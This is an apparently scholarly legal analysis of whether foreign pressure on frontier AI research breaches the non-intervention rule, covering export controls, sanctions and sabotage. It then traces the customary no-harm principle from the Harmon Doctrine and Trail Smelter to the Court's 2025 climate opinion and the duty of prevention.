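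Mingashang, a member of the International Law Commission, proposed in a 2025 syllabus that the Commission study the non-intervention rule. The syllabus is annexed to the Commission's annual report but does not state the Commission's own position. He writes that officials and scholars can recognise the spirit of the rule but are deeply divided about its scope. He also notes that the Commission used the term coercion in its 2001 articles on state responsibility without clearly defining it. In its commentary to those articles, the Commission accepted that serious economic pressure could be coercive if it left a state no possibility of meeting its obligations. The Commission wrote this demanding standard for a different question, namely when a state is responsible for a wrong that it forces another state to commit.

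### Pressure on an AI programme, from criticism to sabotage

A state that owes no international obligation on how it governs frontier AI research may decide that policy freely. If another government presses it to slow down or supervise the research, the lawfulness of doing so usually depends on whether the pressure is coercive. The non-intervention rule also covers only conduct attributable to a state, so no state has intervened if a chipmaker stops supplying a foreign laboratory because its own directors are worried about safety.

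Public criticism is lawful, however harsh. Canada, Denmark and Sweden all distinguish criticism from coercion, and Germany likewise distinguishes coercion from persistent attempts to persuade another government to adopt a particular measure. The legality of deliberate falsehood is more doubtful. Austria's example of a prohibited intervention is a large disinformation campaign about corruption that brings down a government. A foreign ministry may therefore call a laboratory reckless, but it takes a legal risk if it secretly spreads invented reports of a deadly accident at the laboratory on a large scale to force the government to close it.

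A state may usually decide freely whether to disclose information such as the results of a model's safety tests. A demand for that information is not coercive by itself, because the state can refuse. A threat attached to the demand may make it coercive, depending on how serious the threat is.

A treaty proposal concerns foreign policy, which the Nicaragua judgment expressly protects. But a state that receives a draft treaty can decline to negotiate, and the African Union presumes that calls for negotiation are not coercive. This changes if the proposing state uses threats to obtain a signature. Under the law of treaties, a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force is void. Economic threats do not automatically void a treaty, so a state that signed an AI treaty under commercial pressure would find it hard to get out of it.

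Refusing to trade is lawful under the customary rule unless the refusal is coercive, and the Nicaragua judgment makes coercion difficult to show. The first element supports another argument, which the Court did not make. The supplier is also a sovereign state and is in principle free to choose what it exports, so another state's right to choose its AI policy does not include a right to foreign chips, electricity or engineers to carry it out.

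### Chip export controls

Export controls on advanced chips are a harder case because they aim at a rival's AI capability. The latest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, without the rule, Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to supply covered chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

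The threshold for a single data centre, or for several that operate together, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The rule also covers a later change of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers may need a licence before it rents them to a Chinese firm. Data centres that already provide computing power above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also extends licensing for these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the stated ground that the chips could be diverted to China, but excludes qualifying American-owned users.

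China's foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry accused the United States of arbitrary interference in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In the quoted remarks, neither spokesperson named the rule of non-intervention.

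China's complaint is weak on the forced-choice reading. The US Bureau of Industry and Security says it aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). It does not ask China to change any policy or offer to lift the controls in return. The United States is trying to make Chinese AI development slower and more expensive, whatever China decides.

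China has a better argument on the loss-of-control reading. Morrison Foerster describe the rule as part of a series of controls, begun in October 2022, to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for frontier models. A government that cannot obtain enough chips has less practical control over its AI policy. China's 2021 statement on cyber operations, which CCDCOE quote, also describes intervention broadly. It forbids intervention in other states' rights to "survival, security and development" in cyberspace and does not mention coercion. Measures meant to hold back a country's technology could fall within that wording.

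The argument probably still fails, because China keeps the authority to decide its own AI policy even if it loses a supplier. It can still fund AI research, regulate it, and buy or build other chips. If cutting off foreign supplies were enough, every export ban on weapons technology would be an unlawful intervention, and state practice does not support that. The serious-pressure reading would help China more, but it also requires pressure on the state's will, and a restriction that makes no demand exerts little of that pressure.

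The complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" raises the separate question of how far a state may apply its own law to conduct abroad. The United States could exceed the limits on doing so without coercing anyone. The third countries may have more to object to here than China does. A data centre in Malaysia now has to choose between American chips and large Chinese customers, and the choice affects Malaysian economic policy. But the rule imposes this choice on companies, so Malaysia would have to show that the rule also coerced its government.

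A change in US export licensing could alter this analysis. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and less advanced chips. Case-by-case review gives the United States room to bargain. If it refused licences until China halted a particular AI project, it would be making a specific demand about a matter China is free to decide, and the controls would begin to resemble sanctions.

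### Sanctions tied to a change of policy

Suppose that several governments exclude a state's banks from their financial systems and promise to readmit them once the state stops training models above a certain size. If no international obligation limits such training, the demand concerns a choice the state is free to make. The demand is also specific, which satisfies part of the forced-choice reading. The remaining dispute is whether economic pressure can be severe enough to compel a state and, if so, how severe it must be.

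General Assembly resolutions favour the target state. Mingashang lists twenty resolutions adopted between 1984 and 2021 on the use of economic measures to coerce developing countries, and a longer series since 1996 on human rights and "unilateral coercive measures". But he finds that governments still widely tolerate some economic measures in practice. In 1993 the UN Secretary-General reported that there was no clear consensus on when coercive economic measures are improper, and suggested that the UN develop criteria.

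Custom depends on what states do as well as what they believe the law to be. The resolutions show that many states object to economic coercion, but states continue to impose sanctions, and the Court accepted a full embargo in 1986. Moderate sanctions tied to an AI policy are therefore probably lawful under the customary rule. Sanctions that left a small state unable to pay for food or medicine would be much easier to call coercive, and no decision of the Court supports their legality. Governments that carry out sanctions ordered by the Security Council under Chapter VII act on its authority and do not need to rely on this distinction.

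### Covert sabotage

Sabotage is the measure most likely to be unlawful. A foreign agency might damage a data centre's cooling system or introduce errors into a model during training. Even sabotage can fall outside the rule on the forced-choice reading if the agency demands nothing. Norway's example is a deliberate shutdown of critical infrastructure "in order to compel" a state to act in a certain way. A saboteur who only wants to delay a research project might not meet that condition, although the target state could reply that the aim was to make it abandon the project.

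The loss-of-control reading covers sabotage more easily. Britain would treat disrupting hospitals' computers or the national power supply as unlawful if it was coercive, and New Zealand lists significant damage to critical infrastructure as a possible breach. The United States came closer to the AI case in 2021, when it said that coercive interference with a state's ability to protect its population's health in a pandemic, including its ability to conduct vaccine research, could be an intervention. However, a commercial laboratory's next chatbot may not serve an urgent public function as vaccine research does in a pandemic.

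The first element is uncertain when the target is a private company, because a state is entitled to decide its AI policy but damage to one company does not necessarily affect that decision. Switzerland suggests that paralysing a company could amount to economic coercion if the company is important to the whole system. In Costa Rica's view, the rule protects a state's political and economic choices whether public or private bodies carry them out. In a country where one or two firms do most of the frontier research, either view could cover an attack on one of them.

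The saboteur may be in breach even if the target state cannot prove coercion. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the Court condemned Britain for sweeping mines from Albanian waters without Albania's consent. Britain said it only wanted to collect evidence for a court. The judges rejected the claimed right of intervention as a "manifestation of a policy of force", which in practice only powerful states could use. By the same reasoning, a government could not justify sending agents into a foreign laboratory by saying they were looking for proof of danger.

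The point is less settled for operations carried out wholly online. Switzerland and Poland regard some intrusions as breaches of sovereignty even when they are not coercive. Britain denies that sovereignty alone creates a separate rule for cyber operations, so it needs the wider reading of coercion more than the other two do.

Armed force against a laboratory, or the threat of it, falls under the separate and stricter prohibition in Article 2(4) of the Charter.

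### Demands that a state meet its existing obligations

The first element protects only decisions that international law leaves to the state. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1986 that a state can limit this freedom by agreement, even on a matter as domestic as how it holds elections. If a treaty obliges a state to report large AI training projects and the state stops reporting, another party that demands the reports is asking for information the treaty entitles it to receive.

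A government that presses another state to meet a legal obligation may demand only what the obligation requires. If the law requires a state to take proper care but leaves it to choose the means, another government may insist on proper care without interfering with a choice the state is free to make. Insisting that the state close a particular laboratory or adopt the other government's licensing law goes further. Pressure to accept one method can be an unlawful intervention even though the state is obliged to act.

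Some governments favour broader protection for states. Costa Rica says that choices about a political or economic system remain protected "irrespective of a State's new undertakings under international law". This is hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning if it means that a state can sign a treaty and still treat compliance as optional. A more plausible reading is that one promise about AI does not remove a state's protection from outside pressure on the rest of its technology policy.

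The Nicaragua judgment also shows that the obligation must be legal and that the complaining state must be entitled to invoke it. In 1979 Nicaragua's incoming government told the Organization of American States that it planned to hold free elections. The United States later treated this as a solemn commitment that Nicaragua had broken, but the Court found only a political pledge. A government that promises at an AI summit to test its models before release makes the same kind of pledge, unless the text shows that it meant to be legally bound.

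Even if Nicaragua's promise had been binding, it would not have helped the United States, because Nicaragua had made it to the organisation, and only the organisation could monitor it. The Court added that the United States could not use methods that the organisation could not use, and that a breach of such a commitment could never justify force. It reasoned similarly that where treaties protect human rights, the treaties' own monitoring procedures apply, and that mining ports or arming rebels is not a proper way to enforce those rights.

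A lawful demand does not make every means of pressing it lawful. A state that is owed safety reports may ask for them publicly, refuse further co-operation, or use whatever procedure the treaty provides. If it sabotages a data centre to obtain the reports, it violates the other state's territorial sovereignty. If it suspends a trade treaty, it breaks that treaty unless the treaty permits the suspension or the law of countermeasures excuses it.

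Where no treaty covers AI research, such a demand would have to rest on a customary duty, and the main candidate is the no-harm rule.

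## How the no-harm rule arose and became customary law

In 1895 the United States Attorney General concluded that a state owes its neighbours no legal duty over how it uses the resources in its own territory. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada to nearly the opposite principle, and the International Court of Justice later declared a version of that principle to be part of international law. The change rests on a few decisions and declarations, several of which settled less than lawyers often assume.

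### The Harmon Doctrine and the reply to it

By the 1890s American farmers were taking so much water from the Rio Grande that the Mexican city of Ciudad Juárez, downstream, was running short. Mexico complained and asked for compensation. The secretary of state asked Attorney General Judson Harmon whether the farmers' diversions violated Mexico's rights. Harmon answered that international law imposed no obligation on the United States, because its fundamental principle was "the absolute sovereignty of every nation, as against all others, within its own territory". He said that only a nation's own consent could limit that sovereignty. He considered helping Mexico out of courtesy a question of policy and left it to others.

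This view became known as the Harmon Doctrine, the purest form of the claim that what a state does at home is its own affair. Harmon's reasoning was narrower. He contrasted Mexico's complaint with a country damming a river and flooding its neighbour's land, which he called a direct invasion. He considered the shortage at Juárez only a remote and indirect consequence of what the farmers did. Smoke that drifts across a border looks more like the flood than the shortage.

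The United States did not insist on its supposed right, and in 1906 it agreed by treaty to deliver 60,000 acre-feet of water a year to Mexico. McCaffrey (1996), in *The Harmon Doctrine One Hundred Years Later*, concludes from this dispute and other American practice that the United States never followed the doctrine, and doubts that it was ever law. Hall, Tarlock and Valiante (2020), in a chapter on the 1909 treaty on waters shared with Canada, call the doctrine "practically dead on arrival". They quote Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, who told a Senate committee several decades later that nobody could seriously urge such a doctrine any more.

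The failure of Harmon's doctrine does not by itself prove the opposite rule. In the 1906 treaty, the United States agreed to share the water but stated that it was not conceding any legal basis for Mexico's claims. Sharing water without accepting that the law requires it does not create custom.

Canada began from the other extreme in the talks that led to the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, proposing to ban all water pollution with effects across the border. The American secretary of state refused because a downstream complaint could then have blocked any upstream development. The two governments settled on a ban on polluting shared waters "to the injury of health or property on the other" side. Hall and colleagues suggest that geography explains much of this. The United States is upstream of Mexico on most of the rivers they share, but it is often downstream of Canada, and a state in both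 positions has reason to want a rule between the extremes. The few states that host frontier AI research have less reason to want such a rule, unless they fear harm from one another's laboratories.

A more general reply to Harmon came in 1928 in the *Island of Palmas* case, a dispute about who owned a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States relied on Spain's discovery of the island and Spain's 1898 cession of the Philippines. The Netherlands relied on authority it had exercised since the seventeenth century through agreements with local princes. The arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, decided for the Netherlands because actual and continuous authority counted for more than discovery.

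Huber argued that territorial sovereignty gives a state the exclusive right to act as a state in a place, and that this right "has as corollary a duty" to protect the rights of other states there. A state that exercises no authority there cannot perform the duty. Neither party had alleged cross-border harm, and Huber did not say how much harm a neighbour must tolerate. His argument nevertheless draws the opposite conclusion from Harmon's premise, because a state that keeps all other states' officials out of its territory is the only one that can stop what happens there from injuring those states.

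### The smelter at Trail

The smelter stood in a gorge on the Columbia River at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. According to the arbitral decisions of 1938 and 1941, reproduced in Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)*, a Canadian company had run it since 1906, and surface winds generally blew down the valley towards Washington state. The company built two 409-foot chimneys in 1925 and 1927 and greatly increased its smelting of lead and zinc. By 1930 the plant was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day as sulphur dioxide, which injured crops and killed trees on the American side.

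A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that its fumes were doing damage, and paid a number of farmers. The payments stopped after August 1928, when local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. McCaffrey (2006), in *Of paradoxes, precedents, and progeny*, attributes the need for arbitration to an "antique English rule of civil procedure" that prevented the landowners from suing. Under that rule, courts in countries that followed English law would not hear claims for damage to land abroad.

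The two governments first referred the dispute to the International Joint Commission, the body that oversees the 1909 treaty. In 1931 the Commission recommended $350,000 in compensation for all damage up to the end of that year. The company built plants that turned some of the sulphur into acid and fertiliser, and emissions fell, partly because of the Depression. In 1933 the United States complained that the damage was continuing.

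Under a convention signed in April 1935, Canada agreed to pay the $350,000 and the two governments set up a tribunal of three jurists: an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman. The tribunal observed that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage, so it did not have to decide whether Canada was responsible. The governments asked it how much damage the smelter had caused since the start of 1932, whether the smelter had to refrain from causing damage in future, what controls the smelter should adopt, and what compensation, if any, should follow from the answers to the second and third questions.

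In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 for damage from January 1932 to October 1937, with $16,000 for timberland and the rest for other land. It rejected claims for livestock and for property in the town of Northport because the United States had not proved them. It held that the losses of local businesses, whose customers had become poorer, were too indirect and remote to compensate. The International Joint Commission had also refused to compensate lost trade, according to the United Nations record of its report.

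The United States also claimed damages for a violation of its sovereignty, but the only loss it listed under that heading was the cost of its own investigations. The tribunal held that the convention did not cover those costs. It declined to decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty.

### The 1941 principle and the controls on the plant

The tribunal thought it knew too little in 1938 to decide about the future, so it ordered a trial period. Two scientists whom the governments had appointed to assist the tribunal used balloons, aircraft and automatic recorders to study how the gas moved through the valley. In its final decision in March 1941, the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state's territory or to people or property there. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence"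 and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

The first condition sets a threshold of harm and the second sets a standard of proof, and both favour the state of origin. An occasional bad smell would fail the first condition, while ruined crops would fail the second if drought or insects were as likely a cause. At Trail, both governments had been recording sulphur dioxide levels since 1931, which made proof much easier than it would be for a harm that nobody had measured.

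The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, although a private company ran it. It also found that Canada had a duty under international law, apart from the convention, to see that the smelter operated lawfully. It did not examine whether the Canadian government had supervised the company with proper care. That question is central in later law, which treats the duty as one of due diligence.

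The order went further than the principle in one respect, as it barred the smelter from causing any damage, serious or not, for which an American court would award compensation in a suit between private individuals. To prevent such damage, the tribunal set hourly limits on sulphur that varied with the season, wind and air turbulence. For example, if a recorder about six miles from the smelter showed at least 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive 20-minute periods in the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the plant had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour. If the air was also too still to disperse the gas, the plant had to shut down until the reading fell.

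The company had to send both governments monthly summaries of its operations. After 1942 either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, a commission of scientists would decide. The United States had proposed a fixed payment whenever the gas exceeded a set concentration, but the tribunal rejected this because it would hamper the smelter unnecessarily. The smelter therefore stayed open under detailed controls that neither government had designed. Few later decisions have regulated a single plant in such detail.

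### Why one award carried so much weight

The award has obvious defects as a precedent. The tribunal had authority only because both governments agreed to the arbitration, and their convention required it to apply American law as well as international law. *The Flawed Trail Smelter Procedure*, a chapter in *Transboundary Harm in International Law* (2006), edited by Rebecca Bratspies and Russell Miller, is subtitled "The Wrong Tribunal, the Wrong Parties, and the Wrong Law".

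The complaint about the law is partly justified. The tribunal knew of no international decision on air or water pollution, so it relied on the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states. Both of its conditions came from those decisions. Missouri had failed to stop Illinois from sending sewage down a river, partly because Missouri did the same. New York had lost to New Jersey over the pollution of New York Bay because the experts disagreed. Georgia had won against two copper smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying its forests. The tribunal reasoned that the rules between American states applied at least equally between the United States and Canada. But American states belong to a federation with a court that can bind them without their consent, and independent countries have no such court.

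The tribunal also cited a Swiss dispute about danger rather than damage already done. One canton sued another over a shooting range that endangered its territory, and the Swiss Federal Court stopped the shooting. When the second canton planned safety improvements, the court allowed shooting to resume once they were complete. It held that the first canton could not demand the removal of every danger. The tribunal concluded from this that whether an act is injurious depends on the circumstances.

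Despite these defects, the Trail Smelter award became prominent early on because lawyers had little else to cite for decades. Hall and colleagues quote a description of it as the only international decision that deals specifically, and on the merits, with pollution across a border. That description was no longer quite true when they wrote, since the International Court of Justice had ruled on alleged pollution of a shared river in 2010.

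Canada's conduct gave the award a better claim to authority. The tribunal quoted the American jurist Clyde Eagleton, who had written that a state must always protect other states against injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. It found the same principle in international decisions going back to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which required Britain to pay for letting a private shipyard supply a warship to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Canada had the most to lose from the principle but did not dispute it, which is some evidence that states believed it was law. Canada's agreement to pay $350,000 under a treaty shows only what it was willing to promise.

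The principle was also easy to generalise. It covered private as well as public activity, because a state may not "permit" the harmful use of its territory. Later lawyers had only to replace "fumes" with a wider term, which the tribunal itself had not done.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel and the element of knowledge

The International Court of Justice recognised a similar duty in a case that did not involve pollution. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, with serious loss of life. In *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the Court held by 11 votes to 5 that Albania was responsible.

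The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that Albania should have announced the minefield to shipping and warned the approaching warships. In the passage reprinted in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the judges based these duties on elementary considerations of humanity, freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

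The word "knowingly" limits the obligation. The Court refused to presume that a state knows of every unlawful act in its territory merely because it controls the territory. But because this control makes it hard for the injured state to collect direct evidence, the Court let Britain rely more freely on inference. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and the Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without its coastguard noticing. A state that complained about work inside a foreign AI laboratory would face a similar difficulty of proof, but it would have no comparable view of the activity from which to infer that the host state knew.

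*Corfu Channel* is broader than *Trail Smelter* because it covers any act contrary to other states' rights, whatever the physical means. It is also narrower, because it depends on the injured state already having a right that the act violates, as Britain did through its ships' right of passage through the channel. The judgment does not explain how to tell whether a state has a right to be free of a new kind of risk.

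### Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration

Governments gave the duty its most influential wording at the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm in 1972. Principle 21 of the conference's declaration begins with states' sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own environmental policies. The same sentence gives them "the responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas outside any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

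Putting both in one sentence made it hard for a government to cite the right and ignore the responsibility. It also made the declaration acceptable to governments that feared outside control of their development. Developing countries could read the principle as confirming that their mines and forests belonged to them, even though it also offered countries downwind protection from pollution.

Principle 21 leaves out both conditions in *Trail Smelter*. Read literally, it covers any environmental damage, however small, and sets no standard of proof. Governments have not behaved as if they meant this, and later formulations restored a threshold. The *Restatement (Third) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by American lawyers, sets a threshold of "significant injury" and calls for necessary measures "to the extent practicable under the circumstances". Hall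 and colleagues criticize this compromise between sovereignty and protection for leaving the specific obligations vague.

The declaration was not a treaty and did not bind any state. Governments then repeated its central sentence, with small changes, in Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration of 1992, and recalled it in the preamble to the UN climate convention of the same year. Such repetition is evidence of what governments say the law is, but it shows less about how they act when compliance would be burdensome. Two governments had put that question to the International Court of Justice within a year of Stockholm.

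### The French nuclear tests

France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia since 1966. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand brought cases against it at the International Court of Justice. Of the older cases, these most resemble a dispute over frontier AI research, because a government regarded a technology programme on its own territory as vital to its security, and governments thousands of kilometres away said the programme exposed their people to a danger they had not accepted.

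Australia argued that every state, itself included, had a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests by anyone. It also argued that fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, including its right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation, and that the tests interfered with ships and aircraft and polluted the high seas. New Zealand asked the Court to declare that tests causing fallout violated its rights under international law.

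The claim about consent was the most ambitious because it did not depend on proof that anyone had fallen ill. Australia had good reason to avoid needing such proof. Small doses of radiation spread over a whole population may cause some cancers, but nobody can tell which ones, so the standard of proof in *Trail Smelter* would have been very hard to meet.

France refused to take part, which the International Court of Justice (1974) regretted. France wrote to the Court that it had no jurisdiction, mainly because France's 1966 acceptance of jurisdiction had excluded disputes about national defence. France had already answered the substance of Australia's complaint in a diplomatic note, which pointed out that Australia's own radiation advisers had found no danger to public health in the fallout. It argued that without proven damage, the tests broke no rule. If Australia meant that there was a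 legal limit on radioactive pollution, France asked it to identify the exact rule.

This was a strong reply in 1973. No treaty that bound France set such a limit, since France had not joined the 1963 treaty that banned atmospheric tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested in the atmosphere before that treaty, and Britain had done so in Australia with the Australian government's consent. Judge André Gros thought that this history disqualified Australia from complaining. Yet France argued that it had not injured Australians, rather than that it was entitled to injure them. It therefore disputed only whether the conditions of the no-harm principle were met.

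In June 1973 the Court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. France went ahead with two more series of tests. During 1974, however, the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would end its atmospheric tests that year and then test underground.

In December 1974, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six in *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* that Australia's claim "no longer had any object". The majority reasoned that France's public statements were legally binding because France had intended to be bound by them. Australia had wanted the tests to stop and France was now obliged to stop them, so no dispute remained. The Court disposed of New Zealand's case in the same way and never decided whether the tests had been lawful.

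Several dissenting judges objected that a French promise about the future could not replace the declaration on legality that Australia had also requested. Judge Federico de Castro compared the case with Trail and argued that if a landowner can stop a neighbour's noxious fumes, Australia should be able to ask France to stop its fallout. Judge Sture Petrén, who voted with the majority, thought the rules on the legality of such tests were still developing.

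New Zealand returned to the Court in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground nuclear tests. The Court rejected the request because the 1974 case had concerned only tests in the atmosphere, but it added that its decision did not affect states' obligations to respect and protect the natural environment.

The cases are therefore no authority on whether a state may expose others to a risk for the sake of its own security. They do show that a case can end without a ruling even when the complaining states get most of what they want, and that a government can bind itself by a public announcement. If a state that hosts AI laboratories publicly declared that it would halt a particular kind of experiment, and clearly intended to be bound, other states could hold it to that commitment without a treaty.

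### The Court declares the duty to be law

The Court finally endorsed the general duty in 1996, in an advisory opinion for the General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments argued that environmental law forbade their use. The judges replied that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control "respect the environment" of other states and of areas beyond national control, and that this obligation is "now part of the corpus of international law relating to the ...".

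That sentence is more important than its context suggests. The judges' wording is close to Principle 21 but not identical, and a duty to "respect" the environment is arguably weaker than a duty not to damage it. They cited no survey of state practice. The duty also did not settle the question before them, because they held that environmental treaties were not meant to deprive states of their right of self-defence. A state must take environmental damage into account when it judges whether its use of force is necessary and proportionate, but environmental law does not specifically prohibit nuclear weapons.

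The Court repeated the sentence a year later in a binding judgment on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. In 2010 it went further in *Pulp Mills*, a case Argentina brought against Uruguay over factories on the river between them. The judges called prevention a customary rule and traced it to the care that a state must take within its territory. They quoted the *Corfu Channel* sentence about knowing use of territory and concluded that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid "significant damage to the environment of another State".

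The Court had now expressly based a rule about pollution on a duty it first applied to naval mines. The 2010 wording also brought back a threshold of harm, which the Stockholm text and the 1996 opinion had left out. Argentina still lost its pollution claim for lack of evidence, so the rule's recognition as custom did not make a breach easier to prove.

### Whether the custom rests on conduct or on declarations

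Some lawyers doubt that states have ever followed this rule generally enough to make it custom. In 1995 the American scholar Daniel Bodansky pointed out that pollution crosses borders every day and states rarely treat it as a breach of law. He thought such norms describe how governments talk to one another more than how they behave, and suggested calling them "declarative law".

Much evidence supports his view. After fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test hit a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, the United States paid Japan $2 million but said it was not accepting legal liability, much as it had done with the water of the Rio Grande. When the Chernobyl reactor spread radioactive material across Europe in 1986, no affected government brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union. According to McCaffrey, even the United States, which won the Trail arbitration, has more recently equivocated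 about whether the principle behind the award is law.

Defenders of the rule's customary status rely mainly on the courts. Maljean-Dubois (2021), in *The No-Harm Principle as the Foundation of International Climate Law*, considers that status "firmly established" and cites the 1996 opinion for it. She reports the case law accurately, but this does not quite answer Bodansky, because the judges in 1996 did not show the state practice either. Her chapter also argues for applying the rule to greenhouse gases, a use the Court accepted in its 2025 climate opinion.

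A better reply uses the Court's point in the Nicaragua case that breaches do not disprove a rule if no state claims a right to commit them. Canada accepted the principle at Trail, and France denied that it had done any damage. Since Acheson disowned the Harmon Doctrine, it has been hard to find a government that openly claims a right to cause serious injury across a border. Some state practice also comes from national courts. Maljean-Dubois cites the Dutch Supreme Court, which in 2019 called the no-harm principle generally accepted and relied on it in requiring the government to reduce emissions.

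This reply is convincing on whether the rule exists. A government that denied it before the International Court of Justice today would have to persuade the judges to abandon a position they have taken repeatedly since 1996. The sceptics have a stronger case about the rule's detail, since such patchy conduct cannot show exactly how much harm is too much or how sure a complaining state must be. Their objection also gets stronger the less the harm resembles environmental damage, which is the subject of the Court's statements from 1996 onwards. If a foreign AI model disabled a state's hospital computers, that state could cite *Corfu Channel* directly, but it would need a further argument to bring its loss within the later cases.

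## What the duty to prevent harm requires before any harm occurs

The duty of prevention applies before harm occurs, while a government can still change a dangerous project or refuse to allow it. The Trail tribunal, by contrast, gave its final ruling after American farmers had been complaining about the smelter for fifteen years. Two texts describe the duty in most detail: the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), which deals with lawful activities that could injure other states, and the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025).

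The articles never became a treaty. The Commission recommended that governments negotiate one based on its 19 articles, according to the United Nations' *Law Commission Chairman Sees Prevention as Primary Aim*. But the General Assembly only took note of them, as Pemmaraju, who had steered the project through the Commission, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). Judges have since endorsed some of their content. Where the Commission asks for more than the Court has accepted, a government can still object that the extra requirement is not customary international law.

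### When a risk is large enough

The duty arises when an activity carries a risk of significant harm to another state. For the Commission, "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real and measurable effect on something like health, property, industry or farming. This threshold is lower than the "serious consequence" that the Trail tribunal required. States have to tolerate effects below the Commission's threshold, because almost any industry has some impact across a border.

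Article 2 of the Commission's text combines the size of the harm with its probability. A risk can qualify if significant harm is highly probable, or if disastrous harm is possible but improbable. The Court also combined the two factors in 2025, taking its wording from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which had given its own advisory opinion on climate change in May 2024.

Suppose that a government is considering three projects near its border, with these invented figures:

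- A fertiliser plant has an 80% chance each year of releasing fumes that would cost the neighbouring state's farmers $2 million in crops.
- A store of toxic gas has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of a leak that would kill 50,000 people in a foreign city.
- A quarry has a 1% chance each year of raising a dust cloud that would cost a foreign village $5,000 in cleaning.

The duty covers the fertiliser plant because the crop loss, though small for a whole country, is real, measurable and very likely. It also covers the gas store because a leak would be disastrous, even though the chance of one over thirty years is only about one in 330. It does not cover the quarry because the harm is both minor and unlikely.

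Multiplying probability by harm gives an expected toll of five deaths a year for the gas store, and expected damage of $1.6 million a year for the fertiliser plant and $50 a year for the quarry. These figures show why the gas store belongs with the fertiliser plant. But neither the Commission nor the Court prescribes this calculation, and it can mislead. Even if the quarry were certain to raise the dust every year, the harm would be minor and the village would have to tolerate it.

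The duty is harder to apply at the other end of the scale, because neither text gives a minimum probability for a disaster. A chance of one in ten thousand a year plausibly triggers the duty, while one in a billion probably does not, and governments have little guidance on the range between them. The Commission describes a spectrum and leaves each case to be decided on its facts. This uncertainty matters for frontier AI research because experts dispute the probability of the most serious feared disaster, a loss of control.

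The Commission judges risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. A government therefore cannot escape the duty because its officials underestimated a danger or never looked for it. The same test protects a government if harm occurs that no informed observer could have foreseen. The assessment of risk can also change during a project's life. A reservoir that was safe when engineers built it may become dangerous after an earthquake, or new research may reveal a weakness in its materials.

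The climate opinion extended the duty to harm that no single state causes. The Court held that a risk of significant harm can arise from the cumulative effect of many acts by states and private actors, even when nobody can identify each state's share. It rejected several governments' argument that the duty could not apply to climate change because the damage comes from the combined emissions of all countries over time. A government must therefore consider its power stations' emissions in combination with everyone else's, even if its own would be too small to matter alone.

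The Court relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports for the science, so its opinion is a weaker precedent for cumulative risks on which scientists have not reached similar agreement.

### What due diligence demands

Once the duty applies, the state that hosts or controls the activity (the state of origin) must act with due diligence. The Court's phrase in *Pulp Mills*, "all the means at its disposal", does not require a government to spend everything it has on prevention.

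The first requirement is a working system of regulation. In its 2024 opinion, which the Court quoted, the law of the sea tribunal called for legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and enough vigilance to make them work. A government that passed a strict law on toxic gas but employed no inspectors would fail this test.

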